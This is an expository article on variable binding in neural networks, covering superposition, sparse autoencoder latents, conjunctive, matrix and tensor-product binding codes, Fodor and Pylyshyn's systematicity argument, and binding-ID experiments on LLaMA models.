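# Variable binding in neural networks and whether sparse features combine like words

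## What binding is and why a list of features does not settle it

Binding means recording which features belong together. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle and a picture of a blue square beside a red circle contain the same two colours and the same two shapes, so a system that only lists the features present produces the same list for both. The problem came to neural network research from neuroscience. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace its simplest version for networks to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work.

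A little arithmetic shows where the information goes. Give each feature a "one-hot" vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere: red is (1,0,0,0), blue is (0,1,0,0), square is (0,0,1,0) and circle is (0,0,0,1). Build each object by adding its features, and each scene by adding its objects:

- red square and blue circle: (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)
- blue square and red circle: (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

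No later stage can fix this, because any function of the sum gives the same output for both scenes. Longer vectors or different numbers do not help, since a sum does not depend on how its terms are grouped. A single object is unambiguous, because (1,0,1,0) can only be a red square. But if n objects all differ in colour and shape, n! pairings of those colours and shapes have the same sum, so three objects give 6 indistinguishable scenes and four give 24.

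A system that mistakes one of these scenes for the other has made a misbinding, specifically an attribute swap, in which two objects exchange attributes. People make such errors too, and psychologists call them illusory conjunctions. One solution is a conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for each combination, such as "red square" or "red circle", but the number of units multiplies. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures need 30 units as separate features and 1,000 as combinations. Other schemes store the pairings inside a single vector without a unit for each.

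### Activations, features and superposition

Whether a modern network has the problem depends on what its internal vectors contain. A transformer, the design behind most current language models and many image models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and images into patches. Each token or patch gets a vector, which every layer reads and adds to. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is an activation. Layers also move information between positions, so the activation at "square" in "a red square" can carry information about "red". A transformer therefore does not have to represent a whole scene as one sum. But the question still applies to each activation that holds information about more than one thing, and to any stage that pools the activations into a single vector.

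Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They prefer the third but acknowledge that it is slightly circular. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, define a feature roughly as a unit of data useful for later computation, which may concern the input, an intermediate step or the upcoming output. Researchers commonly use the word more narrowly to mean a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space.

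On that view an activation x is a weighted sum of directions:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, with most fᵢ equal to zero on any given input. This view is called the linear representation hypothesis. The famous example in its favour is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It is still a hypothesis, and it has the same problem with the squares and circles. If the only directions are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", both scenes give the same x.

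Networks seem to represent far more features than an activation has dimensions, and this is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for a number of *nearly* perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n. The price is interference. To read feature j, take the dot product of x − b with dⱼ (with all directions of length 1), and the result is

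fⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} fᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

so every other active feature leaks in, in proportion to the overlap of its direction with dⱼ. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest; when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

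When one feature in the pentagon is active at strength 1, its own readout is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two far corners read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the right feature, at a reduced strength of 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are active instead, their sum points at the corner between them. That corner's feature reads 0.62 even though it is inactive, while the two active features read 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once.

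How the features are read back also matters, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the decoder in its definition of superposition. It counts features as superposed only when they have overlapping directions and one decoder, of a type specified in advance, can read every feature back to within a set margin of error. In the paper's example of two features in one dimension, a decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

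Interference and misbinding are easy to confuse, partly because Greff and colleagues use an older term, "superposition catastrophe", for the binding failure. Interference makes it uncertain whether a feature is present. The pairing of features can be lost even without interference, as it is with the four one-hot vectors above, which are exactly perpendicular.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

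Nobody hands the researcher the directions dᵢ of a trained network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that estimates them from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of non-negative numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

W, D, a and c are learned, and z usually has many more entries than x. Training adjusts them to make the following quantity small:

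‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets their relative weight. The SAE therefore learns to reconstruct each activation from few active entries. Some versions use a different threshold function or fix the number of active entries instead.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the method to extract interpretable units from a one-layer transformer. They found more than 4,000 in a layer of 512 neurons, according to Anthropic's summary of the same title.

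Each entry of z, together with its column in D, is a latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) strictly distinguishes latents from features. A feature is something the model actually operates on, while a latent is a direction the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode a feature. The paper calls the set of latents with zᵢ > 0 the signature of an activation. The signature of a phrase of several tokens is the union of its tokens' signatures.

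Distinguishing latents from features is useful because an SAE can split one feature across several latents. Shi and colleagues also point to SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches anything in the model.

Latents can also be more specific than "red" or "square". Wattenberg and Viégas note that the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has no single latent for English prepositions, but has one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. A dictionary with a "red square" latent would give our two scenes different signatures, while one with only the four elementary latents would give them the same signature. Experiments are needed to determine which of these a trained SAE resembles.

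### What a probe finds and what the model uses

The simplest way to test whether activations contain a piece of information is to train a probe, a small classifier, on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes w·x + t from an activation vector x, with learned w and t, and classifies the example as positive when the result is above zero. If it does well on activations it was not trained on, the information can be read from them. A probe for "is the square red?" can score perfectly on pictures of single objects just by detecting red. A test for binding therefore needs pictures in which both colours and both shapes are present and only the pairing varies.

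A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix M that sends the direction d to zero, and no other part of the model uses d. A probe can then recover the strength of d without error, even though the model's output does not depend on that strength.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe a less artificial case in which the direction that best predicts a behaviour is a poor one for controlling it. In their example, a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, so that the activation becomes tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁ for a fixed matrix A. A feature with direction v, such as toxic content, then appears as v when it belongs to the current token and as Av when it belongs to the previous one. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt may learn Av, even though the model's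 next word depends mostly on v. The example is hypothetical, as they say, but they cite several studies that found different best directions for prediction and control.

A causal intervention directly tests whether the model uses a feature. The researcher changes an activation inside the running model, for instance by adding a multiple of d or by copying in the activation from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. On Shi and colleagues' scale for grading claims about features, a probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires both an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Null results need careful interpretation. In the toxicity example, removing Av might have little effect simply because v is still there.

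### Three questions in one

"Do features compose like words?" is at least three questions, and the experiments on networks do not all address the same one.

A brown cow is both brown and a cow, so this combination keeps the features of its parts. Bolik and colleagues call the equivalent idea for latents the union-of-properties hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the signature of "yellow shovel" should be close to the signature of "yellow" joined with that of "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel.

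Whether the effects of the parts add up is a question about the model's behavior. If adding a vector u to an activation changes some output by Δ(u), and adding v changes it by Δ(v), the effects are additive when Δ(u + v) = Δ(u) + Δ(v). Representing the parts as directions in a vector space does not guarantee this, because the later layers are not linear. For example, a unit might output zero for inputs up to 1 and the excess over 1 for larger inputs. If its input starts at zero and u and v each raise it by 0.8, either one alone leaves the output at zero, but both together raise it to 0.6.

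Another question is whether the combination records order and role. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Wattenberg and Viégas use the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Adding the vectors for the two animals gives the same result for both scenes, so the sum does not record which animal is on top.

A system can preserve every part of its input and add the parts' effects exactly, yet fail to represent which part fills which role. For example, if a system represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors and computes its output with a linear map, every word remains in the sum and the output is exactly the total of the words' separate contributions. But "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. Conversely, a network with one dedicated unit per sentence never confuses the two, but "dog"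 is not a part of either unit, so the network has no word-level parts to preserve or effects to add. Evidence of additive composition is therefore not evidence of binding.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The best-known argument that this is a deep problem for neural networks comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind through networks of simple connected units. The paper's central premise is that thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The natural explanation is that the two thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements, but a set of active units has no arrangement. Tagging the features with roles, as in {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, works for one clause but fails for two, because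 "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Making the features as specific as "agent of a loving of Mary" distinguishes the two sentences but requires about as many primitive features as there are sentences. It also leaves systematicity unexplained, since nothing connects a unit for one arrangement to a unit for the reverse.

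Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can represent structure, since it can implement a Turing machine. But they argued that the explanation then lies in the symbols, and the network is only their hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the premise was wrong, because connectionists had made numerous attempts at structured representations. Several more models followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

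The argument about feature sets holds however the dispute about minds is resolved. A set of features alone cannot express who does what to whom, and adding role tags fails as soon as the set describes two relations. A 1988 argument about hand-labelled units cannot settle whether a trained transformer has only such a set, which is an empirical question.

### Objects and variables

The examples so far have mixed two kinds of binding. The coloured shapes require tying features to an object, which Greff and colleagues class as a perceptual binding problem. They class variable binding, which attaches a value to a name or role in language and reasoning, as a cognitive one. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (2017) repeats the linguist Ray Jackendoff's judgement that variable binding is the "nastier" of the two.

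When a picture shows a red square, the color and the shape appear in the same place, so location can serve as a label for what belongs together. In "x = 5", nothing about x suggests 5. They are paired only because a line of text assigns x that value, and the next line may assign it 7. Two variables may also hold the same value, as when Alice and Bob both live in Paris, and the system has to be able to change one without changing the other. Most importantly, it has to answer queries, such as returning "Paris" when given "Alice". A dedicated unit for "Alice lives in Paris" would work if that fact came up constantly in training, but not for a name and a city that first appear together in the prompt.

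## Ways to record which features belong together in a vector

Simply adding feature vectors gives a red square with a blue circle the same vector as a blue square with a red circle. Several codes distinguish the two scenes. The simplest is a conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for each combination of features. Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the others by whether they transform vectors with matrices before adding them, multiply vectors together, or link separate tokens by reference. The choice of code also affects what a sparse autoencoder would find, though predictions about this rest on idealised arithmetic, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe their own arguments as conjectural.

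### One unit per combination

If four units stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order, a red square with a blue circle is (1,0,0,1), and a blue square with a red circle is (0,1,1,0). Every set of these objects has its own vector. Olah (2023) adds in *Distributed Representations* that a later neuron could use a linear function to select any group of combinations, for example black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles.

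The drawback of a conjunctive code is that it needs many units. If objects have k attributes with v possible values each, separate features need kv units, while a full conjunctive code needs vᵏ. With ten values per attribute, adding a fourth attribute takes ten more units in the first code and 9,000 more in the second. Relations can require even more units. With 1,000 kinds of object, having a unit for each case of one kind above a different kind takes 999,000 units.

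O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, replied that this count assumes a separate unit for each combination, while a "coarse" unit can respond to several. Their example has three colours, three shapes and the 18 possible scenes of two objects that differ in both. They use six units for the separate features and add one that turns on for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. Our two scenes are among the 18. Both turn on the units for red, blue, square and circle, but the extra unit is off for the red square with the blue circle and on for the blue square with the red circle. It also separates all the other ambiguous pairs, so seven units are enough, compared with nine in a full conjunctive code. This method depends on having only two objects. Three objects with three colours and three shapes allow six pairings,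 which a single on/off unit can only split into two groups.

O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about the identity, location and spatial relation of two objects on a 4×4 grid. Its 200 hidden units covered 62,400 possible inputs, though even 16 on/off units have enough states to give each input its own label. The network's ability to generalise is better evidence for conjunctive units, which critics had also said were too specific to transfer to new cases. After training on about a quarter of the inputs, it was roughly 95% correct on familiar objects in new locations. On two objects it had never seen, its error levelled off at around 15%. O'Reilly and Busby thought that binding in the brain needs selective attention as well as such units.

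An SAE trained on a full conjunctive code should learn one latent per combination, since each unit has its own direction and few are active at once. The two scenes would then have different signatures. There would be no "red" latent, but a linear probe could still detect red by adding the "red square" and "red circle" units. With the coarse code, the SAE might learn the six features plus a latent that fires for red circles, green squares and blue triangles. This latent would carry all the binding information, but someone looking for a common theme in its examples would probably dismiss it as noise. Image encoders may contain something close to a conjunctive code. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Jeong, 2026) presents an analysis by Uselis and colleagues in which a scene's vector is approximately "yellow square" plus "red circle".

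### One matrix per object

Additive matrix binding represents an ordered pair of vectors (x, y) as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Swapping x and y changes r, so if A marks the agent and B the patient, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different vectors. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices (which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length), the directions Avᵢ and Bvᵢ are all nearly perpendicular. The dot product of r with Avᵢ then shows approximately whether feature i was in x.

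Whether this solves the problem of the two scenes depends on what the matrices mark. Suppose A marks colours and B marks shapes:

- red square and blue circle: A·red + B·square + A·blue + B·circle
- blue square and red circle: A·blue + B·square + A·red + B·circle

These are the same four terms. The matrices record that red is a colour but not which shape is red. Fodor and Pylyshyn's role tags fail for the same reason when a sentence has two clauses.

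One matrix per object does work:

- red square and blue circle: M₁(red + square) + M₂(blue + circle)
- blue square and red circle: M₁(blue + square) + M₂(red + circle)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper gives (M₁ − M₂)(red − blue), which is zero only if both matrices map red − blue to the same vector. For example, M₁ might copy the four features into the first half of an eight-number vector and M₂ into the second half. The two scenes are then (1,0,1,0,0,1,0,1) and (0,1,1,0,1,0,0,1). Each matrix acts as a slot that holds one object. The slots don't need separate dimensions, because random orthogonal matrices can map both objects into the same space in superposition.

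However, the vector now depends on which object goes in which slot. With the blue circle in slot 1 and the red square in slot 2, the original scene becomes (0,1,0,1,1,0,1,0), although nothing in the picture has changed. A scene of n different objects has n! such vectors. A network therefore needs a rule for filling slots, such as order of mention, and it has to check every slot to detect a red square.

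Extra objects also add interference. Random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so reading one feature while s features are active gives an error of about √((s−1)/n). For five objects with four features each, the error is about 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.44 in 100 dimensions.

Additive binding resembles a transformer's attention layers, which multiply information from other tokens by a matrix and add it to the current token's vector. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact, because real layers include nonlinear steps and their matrices are low-rank and not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal to one another. Additive binding can also build trees by nesting matrices. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the vector M₁(loves + A·John + B·Mary) + M₂(hates + A·Bill + B·Sally) keeps the two clauses separate.

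A matrix can also simply rescale a vector. If M₁ leaves vectors unchanged and M₂ halves them, our scenes become (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5). *Order by Scale* reports that a small attention-only transformer encoded order through relative magnitudes like these, rather than through different directions. An SAE with latents for red, blue, square and circle would have all four active in both scenes. The two scenes would have identical signatures, because a signature leaves out how strongly each latent fires, and only those strengths record the binding here.

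### Echo features and the best vector for control

When the matrices do change directions, Wattenberg and Viégas predict duplicates. They let x and y each be a random sum of m feature directions v₁, …, vₘ, with each feature present with probability 1/m, and form

z = x + Ay

for a random matrix A. Each Avᵢ is nearly perpendicular to vᵢ, so z looks like a sparse sum of 2m unrelated directions. A capable SAE should therefore learn v₁, …, vₘ and Av₁, …, Avₘ, which is two latents for every concept. They call the duplicates "echo" features. Three slots would give three copies, and trees could give many more.

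For the coloured shapes, this means eight latents for four features, including "red in slot 1" and "red in slot 2". The two scenes then have different signatures, which preserves the binding. But the overlap between signatures is a misleading measure of similarity. Exchanging the colours of the two objects changes two of the four active latents, while swapping the objects' slots changes all four, so a scene with different objects looks closer to the original than a scene with the same ones.

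Counting latents cannot confirm the prediction, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's width and does not know the true number of features, as Shi and colleagues note. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant latents. They cite a possible real case, in which SAE latents reportedly correspond to predicted next tokens, but leave open how common echoes are in trained networks.

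Because of echoes, the best vector for predicting a behaviour could also differ from the best vector for changing it, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a predict/control discrepancy. In their toxicity example, the echo of v is Av, the direction for toxic content in the previous token. A probe trained only on last tokens might learn Av alone, while one trained across many tokens might learn v + Av.

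Suppose the toxicity of the next word equals 0.9 times the strength of v plus 0.1 times the strength of Av. Subtracting one unit of Av lowers the toxicity by 0.1, compared with 0.9 for one unit of v. The most effective change of a given size is along 0.9v + 0.1Av, a direction that neither probe has learned. An SAE might list v and Av as separate latents, but the researcher would still have to find the weights by intervening on the model.

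### Multiplying the vectors

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed binding two vectors by multiplication, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The tensor product of x and y, also called the outer product, is the table of all products xᵢyⱼ. A scene is the sum of its objects' tables. Let red be (1,0) and blue (0,1), and let square be (1,0) and circle (0,1). With a row for each colour and a column for each shape, the scenes are

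- red square and blue circle: rows (1,0) and (0,1)
- blue square and red circle: rows (0,1) and (1,0)

Multiplying a table by the vector for square returns the square's colour, which is (1,0), or red, for the upper table and (0,1), or blue, for the lower one. The objects don't need assigned slots, since adding them in either order gives the same table. The scheme handles variables in the same way. If the table for Alice and Paris is added to the table for Bob and London, multiplying the sum by Alice's vector returns Paris. Each person's vector still returns the right city if Bob lives in Paris too.

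In this example, the four entries are the four units of the conjunctive code, which is a special case of Smolensky's method. The method is more useful when the vectors are not one-hot, because similar values and similar roles can then have similar representations. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* notes that the role vectors may overlap as long as they are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

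For example, if circle is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the red square with the blue circle has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by square gives (1, 0.6), which is red with some blue mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), because that vector has a dot product of 1 with square and 0 with circle. The vector needed to read the square's colour therefore differs from the one used to write it. The same happens whenever feature directions overlap, so prediction and control can require different vectors even without echoes.

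The table that binds an n-dimensional vector to an m-dimensional one has nm entries, so binding two vectors of length 1,000 takes a million entries, and binding a third of the same length takes a billion. A family of methods called vector symbolic architectures compresses the table back into an ordinary vector. One of them, circular convolution, adds the entries along wrapped diagonals. In our original 2×2 tables, it adds the top-left entry to the bottom-right one and the top-right to the bottom-left. The scenes become (2,0) and (0,2), which are still different, but a red square alone and a blue circle alone both become (1,0). With long pseudo-random vectors, such collisions turn into noise.

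*Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* (2020) found that the compression loses information for sparse vectors in general, but not for those divided into blocks and bound block by block. It is unclear whether trained networks use anything like this. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results from a study of the image encoder CLIP, but also some signs of tensor structure in recurrent networks.

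If a transformer used compressed tensor products, every pair of features would have its own direction, so m concepts would produce up to m² directions. An SAE would tend to learn "red square" rather than "red" and "square". 10,000 concepts have 100 million possible pairs, most of them rare. If two independent features each appear in one activation in a thousand, their combination appears in one in a million. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", a pair that may be too rare for the SAE to learn even if each word is common enough. They call representations that standard methods miss in this way "dark matter".

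The narrow latents for prepositions in scientific and in poetic contexts would fit this account but do not establish it. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest that researchers might recover the simple features if they could factor such latents into their parts. A decoder that multiplies latents as well as adding them could also represent pairs without a dictionary entry for each.

### Tags shared between tokens

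A transformer can also keep the features at separate tokens and mark the ones that belong together. Let t₁ and t₂ be two arbitrary tag vectors. The activations at the important words are then

- "The square is red. The circle is blue.": square + t₁, red + t₁, circle + t₂, blue + t₂
- "The square is blue. The circle is red.": square + t₁, blue + t₁, circle + t₂, red + t₂

To find the square's colour, the network looks for a colour word with the same tag as "square". The tag has nothing to do with squares and works like the identifier that links two tables in a database. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this mechanism, called the binding ID mechanism, in language models. In their version, a fixed matrix extracts the tag from each activation, and two tokens are bound if the extracted tags are nearly equal.

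A network could instead use pointers, where the activation at "red" includes the position of the word "square". The small transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* writes a more structured address that is approximately the sum of an entity part and a relation part.

Tagging needs only one tag per object, however many colours and shapes exist. But the tags preserve the binding only while the tokens stay separate. If a later stage adds up the four activations, a text about a red square and a blue circle gives the same sum as one about a blue square and a red circle: red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂. The sum does not record which features shared a tag, so pooling destroys the binding.

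An SAE can learn a latent for a tag if the tag recurs, for example if the first object mentioned always gets t₁. The latent for t₁ would then be active on both "square" and "red". Even then, the two texts would have the same overall signature, because both contain all four features and both tags. A researcher would have to compare the signatures token by token to tell the texts apart.

If the tags differ from one text to the next, there may be no recurring direction to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that tags only need to be far enough apart to be distinguished, and could otherwise be effectively random. Dictionary learning and linear probes might then find no useful signal, which would make the tags another kind of dark matter. Even if an SAE recovered a tag, the tag would be hard to interpret, because its only meaning is which other tokens share it.

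The evidence so far suggests that the tags are easier to find than this, at least in some models. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) linearly decoded the indices of entities and relations from the activations at attribute words. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest training SAEs on differences between token vectors. With the tags above, subtracting "square" from a matching "red" cancels the tag and leaves red − square, while subtracting it from the circle's "red" leaves red − square + (t₂ − t₁).

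### Composition and superposition compete

Matrix binding and tensor products both multiply the number of directions a network has to store. They therefore rely on superposition, which Olah argues is in tension with composing features at all. He uses an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 work on neural coding, with three shapes and five colours. Giving each combination its own neuron takes 15 neurons, while giving each shape and each colour its own takes eight. Four are enough if each combination gets an arbitrary on/off pattern, since four neurons have 16 such patterns.

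Olah sees two separate strategies in these codes, not increasingly distributed versions of the same idea. The eight-neuron code uses composition. It represents "red" the same way for a circle and a square, so anything the network learns about red applies to both. The four-neuron code uses superposition, and the network again has to treat each combination as an unrelated item.

A set of neurons can represent fewer features if those features can occur in any combination. A set of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same neurons can store up to 2ᵐ items, although reading them back requires a nonlinear step.

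Sparse features lie between these cases. If 100 features can combine freely, representing every combination takes 100 neurons. If at most two are ever active together, there are only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 neurons have enough patterns to represent them all. Thirteen is only a lower limit, because later layers must also be able to read the features. Thorpe's remaining code mixes the strategies by storing colours in superposition with other colours, and shapes in superposition with other shapes.

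A dense code for combinations does not solve binding once there are several objects. If red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle have the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11, then adding red square to blue circle gives 11, and so does adding blue square to red circle. A blue circle alone also has the pattern 11. Binding only becomes an issue when several objects are present, which is also when more features are active and superposition works less well.

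### Why a "red square" latent is weak evidence

An SAE can learn latents for combinations even when the network has only separate features. Suppose every training example shows one colour and one shape, and the network represents each colour and each shape as a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. With one latent for red and another for square, a red square takes a strength of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A single latent pointing halfway between red and square takes a strength of √2, about 1.41. SAE training penalises total strength, so it favours the combined latent.

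*Sparse autoencoders find composed features* tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn individual features or their combinations. It used two pairs of features, and every example contained one feature from each pair. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, and SAEs then learned to reconstruct its activations. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations. When the strengths of the paired features were perfectly correlated, only one of the five SAEs shown recovered any of the original features.

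Commenters objected that the fault lay in the data, not the SAE. When the features' strengths are perfectly correlated, every activation lies along one of the combined directions, and the training data contains no evidence that the original features are more real. The experimenter agreed about that dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

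Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* goes further, arguing that methods that decompose one layer's activations are likely to find statistical patterns in those activations rather than the features the model computes with. In the discussion of the post, Apollo Research adds that an SAE on a single layer cannot show whether the model uses "red" and "square" as separate features or "red square" as one, because the model need not use the sparsest description.

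One commenter replied that this hardly matters, since the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together should account for the effect of "red". That may be enough for questions about red, but it is not enough for binding, because the combined latents can indicate pairings that the activation does not contain. Suppose an SAE has learned all four combinations from pictures of single objects, and the network represents two objects as the plain sum (1,1,1,1). The dot product of that vector with each combined direction is √2. If the encoder projects onto those directions and uses equal thresholds, either all four latents fire or none do, whichever scene the picture shows.

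## Language models keeping track of who has what

A language model given the prompt "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. Where does Alice live?" cannot have learned in training where this Alice lives, so the pairing of Alice with Paris has to be in the activations it computes while reading the prompt. Researchers look for the pairing there with causal interventions.

The error that matters is a misbinding, such as answering "London" when the prompt pairs that city with someone else. Answering "banana" would be a different kind of failure. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, compare only the probabilities of the attributes mentioned in the prompt, so with two people every wrong answer is the other person's attribute. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) likewise counts a "flip" only when the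 model outputs the other entity's attribute.

With two people, a model that has lost track of who has what scores about 50%, and a score near zero means the model has swapped the two people's attributes. However, Feng and Steinhardt's scores don't measure how often the model's first choice would have been an unrelated word.

### The binding ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models bind a pair of items by adding the same tag, called a binding ID, to the activations at both items' tokens. In a prompt that pairs Alice with Paris and Bob with London, the activations at "Alice" and "Paris" would both contain ID 0, and those at "Bob" and "London" would contain ID 1, so the model can match Alice to Paris.

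Their main task is slightly harder than our prompt because the text places Alice in "the capital city of France" and the model has to answer "Paris". Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b.

The hypothesis predicts factorizability, meaning that everything the model uses about an attribute is stored at that attribute's own token. Suppose the model also reads "Carol lives in Rome. Dave lives in Oslo." The researcher then replaces the activations at "Paris" in the first text with those at "Rome", at every layer. Paris and Rome both carry marker 0, so the model should now place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in London.

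Feng and Steinhardt's swaps had this effect. They held the activations at later words fixed, so the change could not come from the model recomputing those words. When they replaced both members of a pair, for example Alice and Paris with Carol and Rome, the model gave the new attribute for the new name. When asked about the removed name, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the candidates.

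Factorizability alone does not show that there is a marker, because the model could pair each name with the nearest city. The hypothesis also predicts position independence, meaning that moving the activations should not change the answers. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention layer instead of storing it in the residual stream, so a researcher can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had traded places. The answers hardly changed, although they would have switched if the model bound names to cities by position.

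Moving the attributes slightly raised the probability of whichever attribute appeared later. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias rather than binding because it does not depend on the name in the question. They correct for it in their accuracy scores by subtracting each attribute's median log probability across questions.

### Changing the marker alone

A more direct test leaves the cities alone and changes only their markers. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model adds the marker to the content:

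- activation at "Paris" = f(Paris) + b(0)
- activation at "London" = f(London) + b(1)

The difference Δ = b(1) − b(0) can be measured, even though b(0) and b(1) can't be observed separately. It is the activation at the second attribute minus the activation at the first, averaged over many texts so that the particular attributes cancel out. Adding Δ at "Paris" and subtracting it at "London" gives f(Paris) + b(1) and f(London) + b(0). Alice still has marker 0, which London now shares, so the model should answer "London" when asked about her.

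The same method works on the names, using a separate difference vector for entities. Changing names and attributes together should leave the model's answers the same, since Alice and Paris then both have marker 1. The table gives the accuracy measured against the original text.

| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Markers exchanged on attributes | 0% | 3% |
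| Markers exchanged on names | 0% | 1% |
| Markers exchanged on both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, on both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because damaging the activations could lower accuracy, but damaging them a second time would not restore it.

The exchange also works when the model has to reason from the pairing. In one test, the text said only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question then added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b scored 73% and 79% on the two people. Exchanging the markers on either the names or the attributes reduced these scores to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both brought them back to 71% and 77%.

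Markers from one task also work in others. Feng and Steinhardt used a capitals task with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, and replaced the differences between its markers with differences measured in other tasks. Differences from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87% accuracy, even though those sentences put both pairs in a single clause. Differences from a task about favourite foods gave 80%, and those from one about coloured shapes gave 71%. For comparison, differences measured in the capitals task itself gave 88%, and random vectors gave 31%. The interventions worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models than in smaller ones.

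Binding IDs do not explain how models handle every task. Feng and Steinhardt also gave Tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, a multiple-choice task that listed the options before the question, for example "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". A second text swapped the letters but kept "Negative" as the first option, so its binding ID should have been the same. Copying only the activations at the end of "Negative" from the second text into the first nearly always changed the letter the model chose. In this task, the activation at the option seems to contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

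### What the marker contains

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the marker is closely tied to the order of mention. Each of their texts lists seven objects in seven boxes, starting with, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activation at the box's letter in this last phrase from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one such direction in order of mention, regardless of their letters.

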